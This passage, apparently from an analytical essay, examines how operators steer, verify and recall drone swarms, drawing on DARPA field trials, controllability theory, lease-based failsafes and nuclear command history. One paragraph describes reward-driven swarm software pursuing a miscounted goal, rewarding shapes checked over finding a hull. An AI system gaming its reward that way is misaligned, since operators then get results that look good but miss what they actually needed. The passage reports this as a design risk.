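Verbruggen expects switching to be the most common method on the battlefield, with operators choosing from a "playbook" of tactics. A playbook is easy to use, but it contains only the tactics its designers thought of. A coastal playbook might include lanes, circles and gathering points but nothing for following an oil slick. Verbruggen similarly compares two American missile systems. Commanders of the naval system Aegis write rules for each mission, while operators of the land-based Patriot choose between preset modes and have less room to adapt them.

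Changing a parameter gives finer control, but the effect on the group can be surprising. Suppose drones flying in a line can exchange messages up to 250 metres apart. Raising the spacing from 200 to 300 metres widens the line from 1.4 to 2.1 kilometres, as the operator intended, but it also breaks every connection between neighbours, so the drones stop coordinating. According to Verbruggen, engineers mostly set parameters during development because the results are unpredictable.

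Besides the simulated scent marks that Scharre suggests, operators can add beacons or simulated predators to the drones' surroundings. A marker meant to bring two drones to the cove might attract all eight, so this method suits experienced operators better than novices.

Most of these methods work indirectly because only the individual drones can receive and carry out orders, and the group's behaviour follows from how they then affect one another. Even a playbook tactic, which looks like a direct order to the group, is usually developed by trial and error. Verbruggen describes engineers making small changes to the drones' algorithms until the group does what they want. This is much less of a problem with a central planner, which can work out a path for each drone and send it.

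Better controls can help with the indirect methods. In *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Bernard, 2025), 20 people steered simulated drones with a hand-held device. They drove a single leader, moved a virtual point that pulled on several drones as if by elastic, or controlled the group's centre, rotation and size. The drones moved to stay in contact with one another, and the device passed the resulting forces to the operator's hand.

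This feedback shortened the task when people drove a leader. When they used the elastic point, the feedback made them feel more effective, but they were not significantly faster. When they used the group's centre, they found the controls more intuitive with feedback and explored a larger area. The three methods were tested in different scenarios, so the results don't show which is best. They suggest that an operator corrects a group better when the controls also convey what the group is doing.

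### What a leader cannot do

Driving a leader has a limit that better controls can't remove. Suppose the operator flies drone 1, and drones 2 and 3 follow it using the averaging rule, applied this time to their positions along the coast. Both followers exchange messages with the leader and with each other. If u is the leader's position and x₂ and x₃ are the followers' positions, then in each round:

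x₂(k+1) = x₂(k) + ε[u(k) − x₂(k)] + ε[x₃(k) − x₂(k)]

x₃(k+1) = x₃(k) + ε[u(k) − x₃(k)] + ε[x₂(k) − x₃(k)]

Subtracting the second line from the first removes u. Writing d for the distance between the followers, x₂ − x₃, this leaves:

d(k+1) = (1 − 3ε) × d(k)

With ε at 0.25, the distance between the two followers falls to a quarter each round. If they start 400 metres apart, they are 100 metres apart after one round, 25 after two and about 6 after three, wherever the leader goes. The operator can take the pair north or south but can't send one north and the other south. Real drones would also have a rule against colliding, so the gap would shrink to a preset spacing instead of zero, but the leader still couldn't change that spacing.

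The result is different if the three drones form a line, with the leader at one end and drone 3 in contact only with drone 2. Suppose both followers start at zero and the operator wants drone 3 100 metres to the north and drone 2 100 metres to the south. The leader can do this in two rounds if it is 1,600 metres north in the first and 1,200 metres south in the second, but no real drone could jump 2.8 kilometres between rounds. The followers also wouldn't stay in place, because drone 3 moves back to 50 metres in the next round whatever the leader does.

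In *Controllability of Multi-Agent Systems from a Graph-Theoretic Perspective* (2009), Rahmani, Ji and colleagues credit Tanner with introducing the problem of whether a single leader can steer its followers to any set of positions, and with finding an exact test for it in 2004. The test uses the network's eigenvectors, which here are patterns of positions that keep their shape as they fade. Rahmani and colleagues show that a leader can steer its followers this way only if no pattern's numbers add up to zero.

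When both followers are in contact with the leader and with each other, the patterns are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The second pattern, which would put the followers on opposite sides, adds up to zero. In the line, the patterns are roughly (1, 1.62) and (1, −0.62), and neither adds up to zero. The theorem assumes the leader can be anywhere at any moment, so the 2.8-kilometre jump counts as possible.

Symmetry in the network is a quick sign that a leader can't fully steer the group. If two followers could swap places without changing the network around the leader, the leader affects both equally and can't steer them independently. So the choice of leader can matter a great deal. In the same line of three drones, a leader in the middle has a follower on either side and can't send them to different places.

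Adding connections that help a group of drones agree quickly can also make the group harder to steer. If all eight drones can exchange messages with one another, the seven followers are interchangeable, so the leader controls only their average position, and an operator can't use differences between the followers to steer them separately.

A lack of symmetry doesn't guarantee that a group can be steered. *Graph Controllability Classes for the Laplacian* identifies asymmetric networks that are uncontrollable whichever followers receive the control signal. Its calculations also suggest that larger asymmetric networks are more likely to be steerable.

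The limit applies to identical followers that the operator can't address separately, so the operator could get around it in practice by adding a second leader. If two leaders hover 300 metres apart with drones 2 and 3 in a line between them, the followers settle 100 and 200 metres along that line and stay there. The operator could also send drone 3 its own destination, but that restores central control of drone 3 and needs a working link to it.

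### Orders that come too soon

A group that reaches agreement by averaging needs time to carry out an order, and a new order can interrupt it. Suppose each change of heading leaves the drones pointing typically 20 degrees apart, and every two seconds they compare headings and halve the difference. If the operator sends one order and waits 20 seconds, the difference averages about 4 degrees over that time. If the operator adjusts the heading every four seconds, it averages 15 degrees. At 20 metres a second, drones whose headings differ by 15 degrees move apart by about 5 metres every second.

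Researchers call the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence". Walker, Nunnally and colleagues tested it in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012) with 21 people, who each steered 40 simulated robots around a square 100 metres wide. The square contained 40 targets, and a target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once. Each robot interpreted a heading order with some error and then averaged its heading with its neighbours'.

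Everyone did the task under three conditions: with no delay, with a ten-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that forecast where the robots would be.

| | No delay | Delay | Delay with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Orders sent | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| How well connected the group stayed (higher is better) | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

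People facing a delay tended to wait for the result of one order before sending the next. Their robots stayed better connected, but they found fewer targets than they did without a delay. This is evidence that frequent orders break up a group, but not that they made this search less successful. The experiment also can't fully separate the effect of waiting from the delay's other effects.

The slow link reduced the number of targets found. Giving the operator a forecast of the robots' positions reversed most of that loss, although it did not shorten the delay.

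Operators could also order the robots to stay close to each other, but not too close. Those who used this order after most heading orders kept the group better connected, but the robots strayed further from the intended heading. Neither these operators nor the others found significantly more targets.

In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) later proved that waiting before giving an order can give a better result in a class of linear systems, and showed how to calculate the best moment for the order. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015), people learned to come close to the best timing, and displays showing the robots' progress towards agreement could improve their performance.

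Such displays address a problem described by Verbruggen, that operators often judge a swarm by its visible shape, which may not show how well it is doing. A tidy formation may still be about to split because its members have conflicting destinations.

Software at the station could also hold each order until the best moment. The delay would be sensible for an order to move the search area but dangerous for an order to clear a helicopter's path. Verbruggen goes further, suggesting that swarms may be unsuitable for tasks that need constant control or urgent decisions. This seems too broad for groups with a central planner, which don't have to settle by averaging, but reasonable as a warning about groups that do.

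### DARPA's 2021 field exercise

The most detailed evidence on supervising a large group comes from DARPA's OFFSET programme. In its final exercise, in November 2021, small drones and ground robots searched a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Adams, Hamell and Walker, who belonged to one of the two teams that built the systems, conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) that one person can.

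Two very experienced users, who had helped develop the system since 2017, took turns as the team's commander. The commander wore a virtual reality headset showing a model of the town, and could launch a prepared mission plan or choose tactics such as surveying a building. The researchers collected data in twelve shifts, four of them in a hotel conference room with simulated vehicles because of rain.

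A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, and other sensors recorded speech and background noise. Every five seconds, software combined the readings into a workload score and classified a score of 60 or more as overload. Of the 12,181 usable scores, 377 (3.1%) were classified as overload, and none was low enough to count as underload. The paper gives the overload rate as 3.2% because it divides by the 11,804 normal scores instead of the total.

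Some periods were more difficult than the overall percentage indicates. On the day official visitors watched, 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed an overload. The longest overload that day lasted three minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were active, disabled or in need of new batteries. The longest of the whole exercise came the next day and lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while the commander was trying to issue orders despite network faults.

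One commander described another network problem, in which position reports had fallen at least half a minute behind. The team knew the display was wrong but kept sending orders. "We were flying blind," the commander said. The team could still issue corrections, but it had largely lost the ability to observe the platforms.

On 17 November, the team launched a mission at 1:31 pm on a day with gusts of up to 28 miles an hour, and some of the older drones began falling almost immediately. For a few minutes, the commander's display wasn't receiving positions, and the commander couldn't send orders until that was fixed. The first attempts to recall the older drones came at 1:37 pm.

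The commanders' comments help explain why the workload was usually manageable. Normally they chose a tactic and the software picked suitable vehicles. One commander felt "red lined" when the software couldn't be trusted to do this. On one occasion the commander had to select simulated drones by hand, because launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. The number of vehicles one person could supervise therefore depended heavily on how many needed individual attention.

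The same commander said that running a prepared plan took little effort, but that there was no real way to change the plan when new information arrived. The commander had to issue separate tactics instead. The workload may have been low partly because the interface let the commander correct so little.

The exercise has limits as evidence about a swarm of 100. On the main test days, the team had between 81 and 93 real vehicles and added simulated ones. During the visitors' shift, 74 different real vehicles took part in the first 35 minutes. The total later reached 103, including simulated vehicles, but they were not all active at once. The team used 110 different vehicles in the final shift, when both commanders worked together.

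The commander also had a great deal of help from other people, who changed batteries, watched for danger and relayed instructions from the team leader. The vehicles found printed markers, which are much easier for software to identify than people or weapons. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises but found it of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact.

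The system was also quite centralised. The vehicles planned their own routes, but they sent their positions to a central dispatcher, a program that translated the commander's orders and usually chose which vehicles would carry them out. The system was designed for a commander who was nearby and had a fast, reliable link, although the real network often failed. The exercise therefore tests how well one person can supervise many vehicles through a central program. It provides much less evidence about controlling a group that divides work by auction or moves as a flock without a leader.

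The workload scores are uncertain too. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model of someone supervising a single large drone. Stress appears to have raised the physical workload scores by increasing the commanders' heart and breathing rates. More importantly, the sensors measured effort, and a relaxed commander can still misunderstand what the vehicles are doing.

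### Eight drones and two bays

A group of drones is particularly hard to predict when it shows emergent behaviour, a pattern that arises from the drones' interactions and is not in any single drone's rules. Hälterlein (2025) points out in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* that armed forces both want and fear such behaviour. In a 2016 Pentagon test of 103 small Perdix drones, a few appeared to crash, and officials praised the group's ability to rearrange itself and maintain coverage. That freedom to adapt can also produce unwanted patterns.

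Suppose the eight drones are searching two bays 1.2 kilometres apart and should split evenly between them. Once a minute, each drone receives a count of the drones in each bay. If its own bay has more, it flies to the other. The search starts with five drones in the north bay and three in the south.

| Count | North bay | South bay |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 3 |
| Second | 0 | 8 |
| Third | 8 | 0 |
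| Fourth | 0 | 8 |

All five northern drones receive the same count and leave together. A minute later, all eight drones are in the crowded bay, so they all fly north. They shuttle back and forth until their batteries run low, even though each drone is following its rule correctly and none has a rule to shuttle. Because each crossing takes a minute, they search almost nothing.

A random choice can fix this. If each drone in the crowded bay has a 50% chance of moving, every uneven split has at least a 15% chance of becoming four and four at the next count. Once the split is even, no drone moves. The drones are more than 95% likely to settle within 20 counts.

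The operator can then predict how many drones will end up in each bay, but not which ones. This matters only if the drones are not interchangeable, for example if only drone 5 carries a life raft and the operator needs it in the north.

Hälterlein notes that failures can also come from an operator's intervention or from surroundings that the designers didn't anticipate. Suppose the drones have settled with four in each bay, and the operator sends one more to the south bay. Each of the five drones now there, including the new arrival, has a 50% chance of leaving at the next count, so one order could cause all five to leave. Giving the new arrival a fixed assignment would prevent this, but only if the other drones were also set to exclude it from their counts.

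Hälterlein argues that the uncertainty can't be eliminated, because the interactions that make a swarm adaptable also make it risky. This is plausible for a group that meets unfamiliar conditions, but not for every emergent pattern, since anyone who works through the counts can predict the shuttling exactly.

### Checking the members and checking the group

The two bays illustrate Verbruggen's argument that checking each member of a swarm doesn't verify the group. An engineer could test one drone while the other seven stay still. The drone would pass by moving from the bay with five drones to the bay with three, which would make the split even. All eight could pass the same test and still shuttle between the bays when they fly together.

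Engineers can use formal methods, which prove mathematically what a program will do, to check the behaviour of the whole group, starting from the rule that each drone follows. In the simple version of the problem, only nine splits are possible, from no drones in the north to all eight. An engineer can go through all nine and show that, under the random rule, the group can always reach an even split and never leaves it.

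The number of cases grows very quickly as drones are added. Suppose each drone can be in any of 100 places, with four headings and ten battery levels. One drone then has 4,000 possible states, and eight drones together have about 6.6 × 10²⁸, far too many to check one by one. Engineers can sometimes avoid this by counting how many drones are in each state instead of tracking them individually, as with the nine splits, but this works only when the drones are interchangeable.

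Other proofs don't list cases. The limit on a leader's ability to steer a group is derived from the members' rules and connections, and so is Schildbach's guarantee that robots following certain braking rules never collide. Verbruggen is therefore right that testing the members separately is not enough, but some properties of the group can still be proved. Verbruggen accepts that verification is "not fundamentally impossible" and described it in 2019 as an active area of research.

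Verbruggen's stronger objection is that real swarms often break the assumptions behind such proofs. Messages arrive at different times, members act partly at random, and none has complete information. Timing alone can reverse the result in the two bays. If the drones decide one after another, each using an up-to-date count, only one moves south and the split becomes even, so the original rule works. A simulator that updated the drones in turn would not reveal the fault.

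Large-scale testing can find problems that nobody thought to include in a proof. If 3,000 independent simulated searches all succeed, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in a million would take about 3 million searches. Computers can run that many, but the result applies only to the conditions in the simulator. Verbruggen notes that most swarm tests take place in simulations or controlled laboratories, without the disturbances that cause much of a swarm's unpredictability.

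When the team in the DARPA exercise launched many real vehicles at once, large numbers blocked one another, even though each had planned its own route. The vehicles tried to clear the jams themselves, and the commander could "nudge" one that stayed stuck, making it move a set distance and plan again. Simulated vehicles couldn't be blocked, so launches using only simulated vehicles showed no jams, even with more than 100.

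An engineer can partly close this gap by checking a proof's assumptions during the mission. For the two bays, the station could monitor whether every drone was receiving recent counts and warn the operator if one wasn't. The operator would then know that an even split was no longer guaranteed, but not what the drones were about to do.

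## Orders to stop or return

An operator who can't predict what the drones will do next may still want to call them back. Recall is the hardest part of controlling a scattered group, because the order has to reach every drone, including those with the worst radio reception. If the coast station broadcasts a stop order once and each drone has a 20% chance of missing it, all eight will receive it only 17% of the time. The drone that misses it may well be the one behind the headland, whose position the operator is least sure of.

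Repeating the order a few times makes it much more likely that every drone receives it. If each loss is independent, five broadcasts leave about a 1 in 390 chance that at least one of the eight drones has missed them all. The operator can also ask each drone to confirm, but the drone then has no evidence that its confirmation arrived. If the station acknowledges the confirmation, the station has no evidence that its acknowledgement arrived.

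### The two generals

The computer scientist Jim Gray described this difficulty in 1978. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) calls it the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable. The best-known account is in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990). In it, two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills above an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger on any trip. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too.

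Suppose that on this night every messenger gets through:

1. General A sends the message "attack at dawn". It arrives, but A doesn't know that, so A can't safely attack.
2. General B sends back a confirmation. A now knows that B has the plan. But B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and A won't attack without it.
3. A confirms the confirmation. B is now satisfied on that point, but A doesn't know whether this latest message arrived, and B won't attack without it.

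Every further message leaves its sender with the same doubt. To prove that no number of messages is enough, suppose that some exchange did work, and consider its last message. The sender attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals must always attack together, the receiver has to attack even if it didn't arrive. The exchange would therefore have worked without that message. The same reasoning removes the next-to-last message, and so on until none are left. But an exchange with no messages can't work, because B would never have heard of the plan.

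### Common knowledge

Halpern and Moses explain the result in terms of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. They prove that the generals can guarantee a joint attack only if the attack is common knowledge. Each message that arrives adds at most one of these levels of knowledge, so no finite number of messages can make the attack common knowledge.

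They also prove, more generally, that if messages may fail to arrive, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have done so with no messages at all. The time, for example, is common knowledge among people who share a clock. Eight drones with synchronised clocks and a rule, set before take-off, to turn home at five can therefore turn together without exchanging messages.

Uncertain delivery times can also be an obstacle, even when no message is lost. Suppose every message arrives either immediately or after a fixed delay, and nobody can tell which. Each further level of knowledge (the sender knows that the receiver knows, and so on) then takes one more delay to reach, so the chain is never complete. Halpern and Moses show that a shared clock and a timestamped message solve this problem. Drones that receive an order to "turn home at 14:05" are therefore better synchronised than drones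 told to "turn home now".

The theorem rules out certainty about joint action, but it doesn't show that a stop order is unlikely to arrive. Halpern and Moses say the generals can coordinate with high probability if messengers usually get through. Most recalls don't need the whole chain of confirmations. If a helicopter has to enter the block where drone 5 is searching, the commander orders the drone to leave, waits for confirmation that it has left, and then sends in the helicopter. Drone 5 doesn't need to know whether its confirmation arrived, because leaving unnecessarily would waste only some search time. One order and one confirmation are enough to make the helicopter's entry safe, although neither is guaranteed to get through.

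The theorem matters more when acting alone is dangerous for both parties. If drones 3 and 5 are carrying a life raft between them and only one turns home, they drop it. Randomised decisions can reduce this risk even if an enemy chooses which messages to block. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) says the remedy "is to change the problem" by accepting a small probability that the two disagree.

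In Varghese and Lynch's method, one drone picks a secret whole number at random from 1 to R, where R is the number of rounds of messages, and includes it in its messages. Each drone counts the levels of the chain it has reached, and turns home only if its count is at least the secret number. The two counts never differ by more than one. If the enemy cuts communication when drone 3 has counted 40 levels and drone 5 has counted 41, they disagree only if the secret number is 41. With 100 rounds, the chance of that is 1 in 100.

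Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that if the drones must turn home whenever every message arrives, no method can guarantee a chance of disagreement below 1 in R after R rounds of messages. At 0.6 seconds a round, reducing the risk to 1 in 1,000 would take ten minutes. If messages are instead lost at random, with a one-in-five chance each time, a drone misses all five repeats of an order only once in 3,125 times. The method that relies on a secret number assumes that the enemy can't read the messages, since anyone who knew the number could cut communication at the worst moment.

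### Permissions that expire

A designer can also choose what the drones do when no order arrives. They might continue unless told to stop, or stop unless the station keeps renewing their permission to fly.

Computer scientists use the term "lease" for a permission that expires. Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed leases in *Leases* (1989) for computers that keep local copies of shared files. In their design, a crash or a broken connection slows the system but doesn't make its data wrong, and short leases keep the slowdown small. Similarly, a drone with an expiring permission loses search time when its link fails, but it doesn't keep flying long after the commander has withdrawn permission. As with any lost-link behaviour, this helps only if stopping is safe where the drone is.

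Expiry also lets the operator infer that a drone has stopped without receiving any message from it. If drone 5 doesn't answer a stop order, it may have stopped or it may still be flying. If its permission ran out a minute ago, the operator can count on it having stopped, provided its clock and software work. However, a permission might take a minute to run out, while a stop order arrives in 0.6 seconds when the link is good. The operator would therefore send the stop order and also end the renewals.

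### How many misses to allow

Suppose the station sends a renewal every 10 seconds, each drone misses 20% of them, and permission lapses after five misses in a row. A needless stop begins with a renewal that arrives, which has a probability of 0.8, followed by five that don't. Counting only runs that follow a successful renewal avoids counting a long run more than once. There are 360 renewals an hour, so for eight drones:

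expected needless stops in an hour = 8 × 360 × 0.8 × 0.2⁵ = 0.74

If the events are rare and independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.74), or about 52%. Allowing ten misses instead of five replaces 0.2⁵ with 0.2¹⁰ and reduces the chance to roughly 1 in 4,000. But a drone can then fly for 100 seconds after its last renewal, so at 20 metres a second it can travel 2 kilometres, instead of 1, while it cannot be recalled.

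| Renewals sent every | Misses allowed | Chance of a needless stop in an hour | Distance flown beyond recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 5 | 52% | 1 km |
| 10 s | 7 | 3% | 1.4 km |
| 10 s | 10 | 1 in 4,000 | 2 km |
| 5 s | 10 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 km |

The last row seems to avoid the trade-off. Sending renewals twice as often allows ten misses within the same 50 seconds, and short messages use very little of the link's capacity.

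All these figures assume independent losses, but real losses tend to come in bursts. Suppose drone 5 spends 90 seconds behind the headland and misses nine renewals sent 10 seconds apart. Under the ten-miss rule, it stops if it also misses the renewal just before or just after, a 36% chance. The "1 in 4,000" figure is then of little use for the search. If renewals were sent every 5 seconds and the limit stayed at ten misses, the drone would miss about 18 and would certainly stop. The designer needs to know how long the gaps in coverage last, as well as what share of messages is lost.

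Common autopilots already work in a similar way. A drone running the open-source ArduPilot software can monitor a regular signal from its ground station and change mode when the signal stops. According to ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*, a multi-rotor drone stays in the emergency mode when contact returns, until someone changes the mode. That prevents a brief return of the signal from restarting a mission that the operator wanted to end, but it means the operator has to change the mode after each false alarm. PX4, a rival autopilot, usually holds position for a set time before acting, so that the user can notice and override the action, according to its *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*.

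False alarms can also lead people to switch the protection off. In *Failsafe Changes*, a discussion on an ArduPilot forum, a user complains of constant emergency modes even though the drone's data was still arriving. Someone replies that the time limit might be too short for that radio and that the user might want to disable the function for now. People could easily switch off a five-miss rule too if it stopped a drone in about half of all hours, and the commander might then wrongly believe that permissions still expire.

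### Jamming and forged messages

An enemy would exploit the two defaults in opposite ways.

| What happens | Continue unless told to stop | Stop unless permission is renewed |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy jams the link | The commander loses the veto | The whole group halts |
| The enemy forges a message | A false stop order halts the group | A false renewal keeps it flying |

An enemy who knows the schedule can halt a group that depends on renewals by jamming in a short burst every 10 seconds. The station could make this harder by sending renewals at irregular times, but continuous jamming would still work. An armed force that expects heavy jamming therefore has a strong reason to let its drones continue without renewals, even though that removes the veto in the conditions where mistakes are most likely.

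A drone can have different defaults for different actions. In the coast search, drone 5 might continue along its lane for half an hour without renewals, but need fresh permission to drop below 60 metres, where a helicopter might be. A jammer could then stop it from taking close-up pictures but not from searching. An armed drone could similarly keep watching a road after its permission to attack had run out. This seems better to me than one default for the whole platform, because the harm from a needless stop and the harm from an action nobody can call off both vary between decisions.

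### Passing the order along

Other drones can relay a stop order to places the station can't reach. Suppose drone 5 is behind a headland, out of contact with the station but in range of drones 4 and 6. If every message has a 20% chance of being lost, the order has a 64% chance of arriving through each of them and an 87% chance of arriving through at least one. Without relaying, it would never arrive. In open water, with all seven other drones relaying, the chance that drone 5 misses a single order falls from 1 in 5 to about 1 in 6,400. Distribution can therefore make recall more reliable, although people more often see it as a threat to central control.

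*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a network of this kind, built for the same DARPA programme as the 2021 field exercise. Its designers first used fixed Wi-Fi access points, but concrete buildings left large areas without a signal. They then gave the vehicles radios that relay one another's messages. For important messages, each device also regularly broadcasts a sequence number, so a receiver can detect a gap and request what it missed.

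The operator also had a separate emergency channel that could make all the aerial drones land and disarm at once. The separation was sensible because a fault that overloaded the main network wouldn't also block the stop order. But the emergency channel and all the main network's radios used the 2.4 GHz range, so a jammer covering that range could affect both.

Renewals need more care than stop orders if drones relay them. If each drone could issue a fresh renewal to its neighbours, the eight could keep one another flying long after the commander stopped sending them. Each renewal should therefore carry the time the station sent it, and the 50 seconds should run from then, however many drones pass it on.

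Relaying also spreads forged orders, so the drones have to check who sent each one. CISA's *ICS Advisory*, a warning from the US cybersecurity agency, describes a train radio protocol that lacks this check. The protocol links the front and rear of some trains and uses a checksum, which detects accidental errors but doesn't prove who sent a message. Remote braking was a safety feature, but someone with a software-controlled radio can use it to attack the train by creating valid brake commands and sending them to the device at the rear.

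A secret key or a digital signature lets a drone reject messages that an outsider made up, but it doesn't stop an attacker from recording a genuine message and sending it again later. *Group Authentication for Drone Swarms* (2021) lists this "replay attack" among the threats when a new drone joins a group, and requires the newcomer to have its own private key. For renewals, a drone can also use the time in the message to reject a copy that is too old. It is also safer if the drones can check the station's signature but can't produce it. If all eight shared one key for writing orders, an enemy who captured drone 5 could give orders to the other seven.

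### "Always" and "never"

The designers of nuclear command systems faced a more extreme version of the choice between the two defaults. Feaver and Geers describe it as the "always-never dilemma" in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*. Political leaders wanted the weapons always to be available, even after a surprise attack, and never to be used by accident or without authority. Many measures that served one demand put the other at risk. Leaders also wanted unusually strict civilian control, which could make the dilemma worse.

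American bombers turned back by default. The head of the US Air Force explained the procedure to the other service chiefs in a 1958 note, published as the State Department's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*. Crews would take off on warning of an attack, fly towards their targets and return from a set point unless they received a "go" word. In tests, the word reached 95% of the aircraft. The other 5% would have turned back in a real war, so the default made it less certain that bombers would always attack when ordered. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* says that in a false alarm, headquarters would almost certainly recall the bombers before they reached the set point, so the default was a second safeguard in case the recall order failed.

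The memo is right that bombers gave leaders time to correct a mistake and that missiles could not be turned back once launched. But it goes too far in saying that launching bombers this way would not carry "the slightest risk" if the alert proved false, because an aircraft carrying nuclear weapons can crash on its way home.

Leaders also protected the "always" side by delegating launch authority. Between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, up to seven senior commanders could launch nuclear weapons in certain circumstances, for example if an attack had cut them off from the president. Feaver and Geers point out that such a commander had to possess everything needed for a launch, so no technical lock could prevent an unauthorised launch. Delegation therefore sacrificed some of the "never" side and some civilian control. Arceneaux argues that delegating launch authority to lower-level commanders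 early in a nuclear crisis makes the situation less stable.

Missiles could also have had a stop order. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, notes that officers could destroy a test missile in flight but not an armed one. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* cites the writer Eric Schlosser's account that the US bomber and missile command refused the feature because the Soviets might find a way to forge the order and destroy every missile at once.

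Frankel argued that good codes could meet this objection. With a random code of 32 binary digits, an enemy allowed 100 guesses would have about a 1 in 43 million chance of success. Spies were a greater worry, so Frankel proposed storing parts of each code in different places. He also proposed a second code that would permanently switch off a missile's ability to receive a stop order, so that an enemy who had stolen the stop code could no longer use it. Leaders would send this second code only after an irrevocable decision to attack. This would protect "always" once war had begun, but leaders could no longer correct a mistake after sending it.

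The comparison with drones is limited because nuclear deterrence depends on convincing an enemy that the weapons will work, which makes the "always" demand exceptionally strong. A search drone that stops for no reason usually wastes a few minutes. But a commander can borrow the idea of giving up recall deliberately, for a known purpose, instead of losing it to a hill or a jammer. Before drone 5 flies behind the headland, the commander could grant it a single ten-minute permission in place of the usual 50 seconds. The drone might then fly up to 12 kilometres beyond recall, so the commander would first have to decide whether it could harm anything within that distance.

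## Commanding by purpose and limits, and who answers for the result

Before drone 5 flies behind the headland for ten minutes, the commander has to decide what it should try to achieve there and what it must not do. Armies face the same problem when they send people out of contact, and many use an approach called mission command. The superior states the purpose and limits of a task, and the subordinate chooses how to carry it out.

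In the coast search, a detailed order would be "fly lane 5 from south to north at 60 metres". A mission order would be "find the crew before dark, and keep out of the helicopter's airspace". If rain covers the southern end of the lane, a pilot with the mission order can start from the north without asking. In *Mission Command in a Multi-Domain Littoral Environment*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, Miller stresses that the subordinate must still act in line with the superior's intent. Some versions of mission command include a right to disobey an order that no longer fits the situation.

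### Prussian origins

Mission command, or *Auftragstaktik*, developed in the Prussian and later German army during the nineteenth century, notably under Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857. Moltke moved separate armies by rail over distances too great for one headquarters to direct every action, and he did not expect a detailed plan to survive the first serious contact with the enemy.

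According to Miller, the British and Americans adopted the idea after the Second World War because they believed it explained Germany's tactical achievements. Miller's main argument for why it works comes from the political scientist Stephen Biddle. In the early nineteenth century, troops fought in dense formations that a commander could often watch directly. As rifles and artillery became deadlier, soldiers had to spread out. By the end of the First World War, even junior officers could hardly see or shout to most of their own troops. Orders from above arrived late and were based on poor information.

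In *Command in War* (1985), Martin van Creveld, the historian who described the commanders stacked in helicopters over Vietnam, sets out two ways for an army to deal with a lack of information. It can try to collect and process more at the centre, or it can divide the task into parts that smaller units can handle with the information they have. He argues that dividing the task has usually worked better, because no headquarters ever gets rid of uncertainty, and a larger one needs more information just to run itself. In the coast search, strengthening the centre would mean a link with more bandwidth and a second operator, while dividing the task would mean giving each drone its own stretch of coast and letting it choose its path.

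Scholars have also credited mission command with Israel's victory in 1967 and Ukraine's resistance to the Russian invasion. These cases are suggestive, but the armies also differed from their opponents in training and equipment. The German case may be weaker than it looks. Miller cites the historian David Stahel, who argues that the German army of the Second World War usually centralised its tactical decisions, and that some senior officers were going their own way rather than showing disciplined initiative.

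### Whether a drone can be such a subordinate

Extending mission command to drones makes sense only if they share the commander's purpose, understand their surroundings, report back when they should, and can answer for what they do.

People share a purpose easily. A lifeboat officer with orders to search the southern bays would stop for a swimmer on the way, because the orders are obviously meant to save lives. Software pursues whatever goal its designers gave it. UNIDIR's *Robotic Swarms*, a brief from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes swarms that weigh the costs and rewards of possible actions and choose the one with the highest reward. If the reward counts shapes checked per hour, drone 5 will do better by checking twenty patches of foam than by looking for one dark hull among rocks. A designer can fix this by giving hulls a higher value, but only after thinking of the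 problem. The gap between the intended goal and the rewarded one is the bias in the report-or-delegate model, and it tends to grow when a mission depends on purposes that nobody wrote down.

The drone has the newest pictures of its surroundings, much the same advantage that human subordinates had over distant generals, but it may misread them. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), an account by the Swedish software company Scaleout of its own drone trial, warns that a fixed detection model reflects the conditions of its training and performs worse when it meets camouflage or new types of target. Fog made detection harder for the models in the trial. In an unfamiliar place, a detection program may still label what it finds with full confidence, whereas a person would usually notice that the place was unfamiliar.

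Drones have an advantage over people in reporting back, because a fixed program does not conceal its mistakes on purpose. Scaleout's drones store their detections when they lose contact and send them when the link returns. But a good subordinate also reports when the plan no longer makes sense. If fishing floats covered a bay, a pilot would radio that searching it from the air was pointless, while Drone 5 might report 40 floats as 40 contacts unless someone had programmed it to recognise the problem.

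Drones do not meet the last condition at all. An officer who misuses freedom of action can lose the command or face a court martial, which encourages care and means that the superior does not take all the blame. Punishment has no effect on a drone, which leaves the commander in the position Pigeau and McCann warned about, with the same responsibility but less authority.

The form of a mission order therefore transfers to drones better than the relationship between commander and subordinate behind it. A human subordinate who shares the commander's purpose can use it to guide decisions in many of the cases that the limits leave out. A commander can rely on a drone much less to do this, so the limits have to be tighter.

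### Generals who direct small actions

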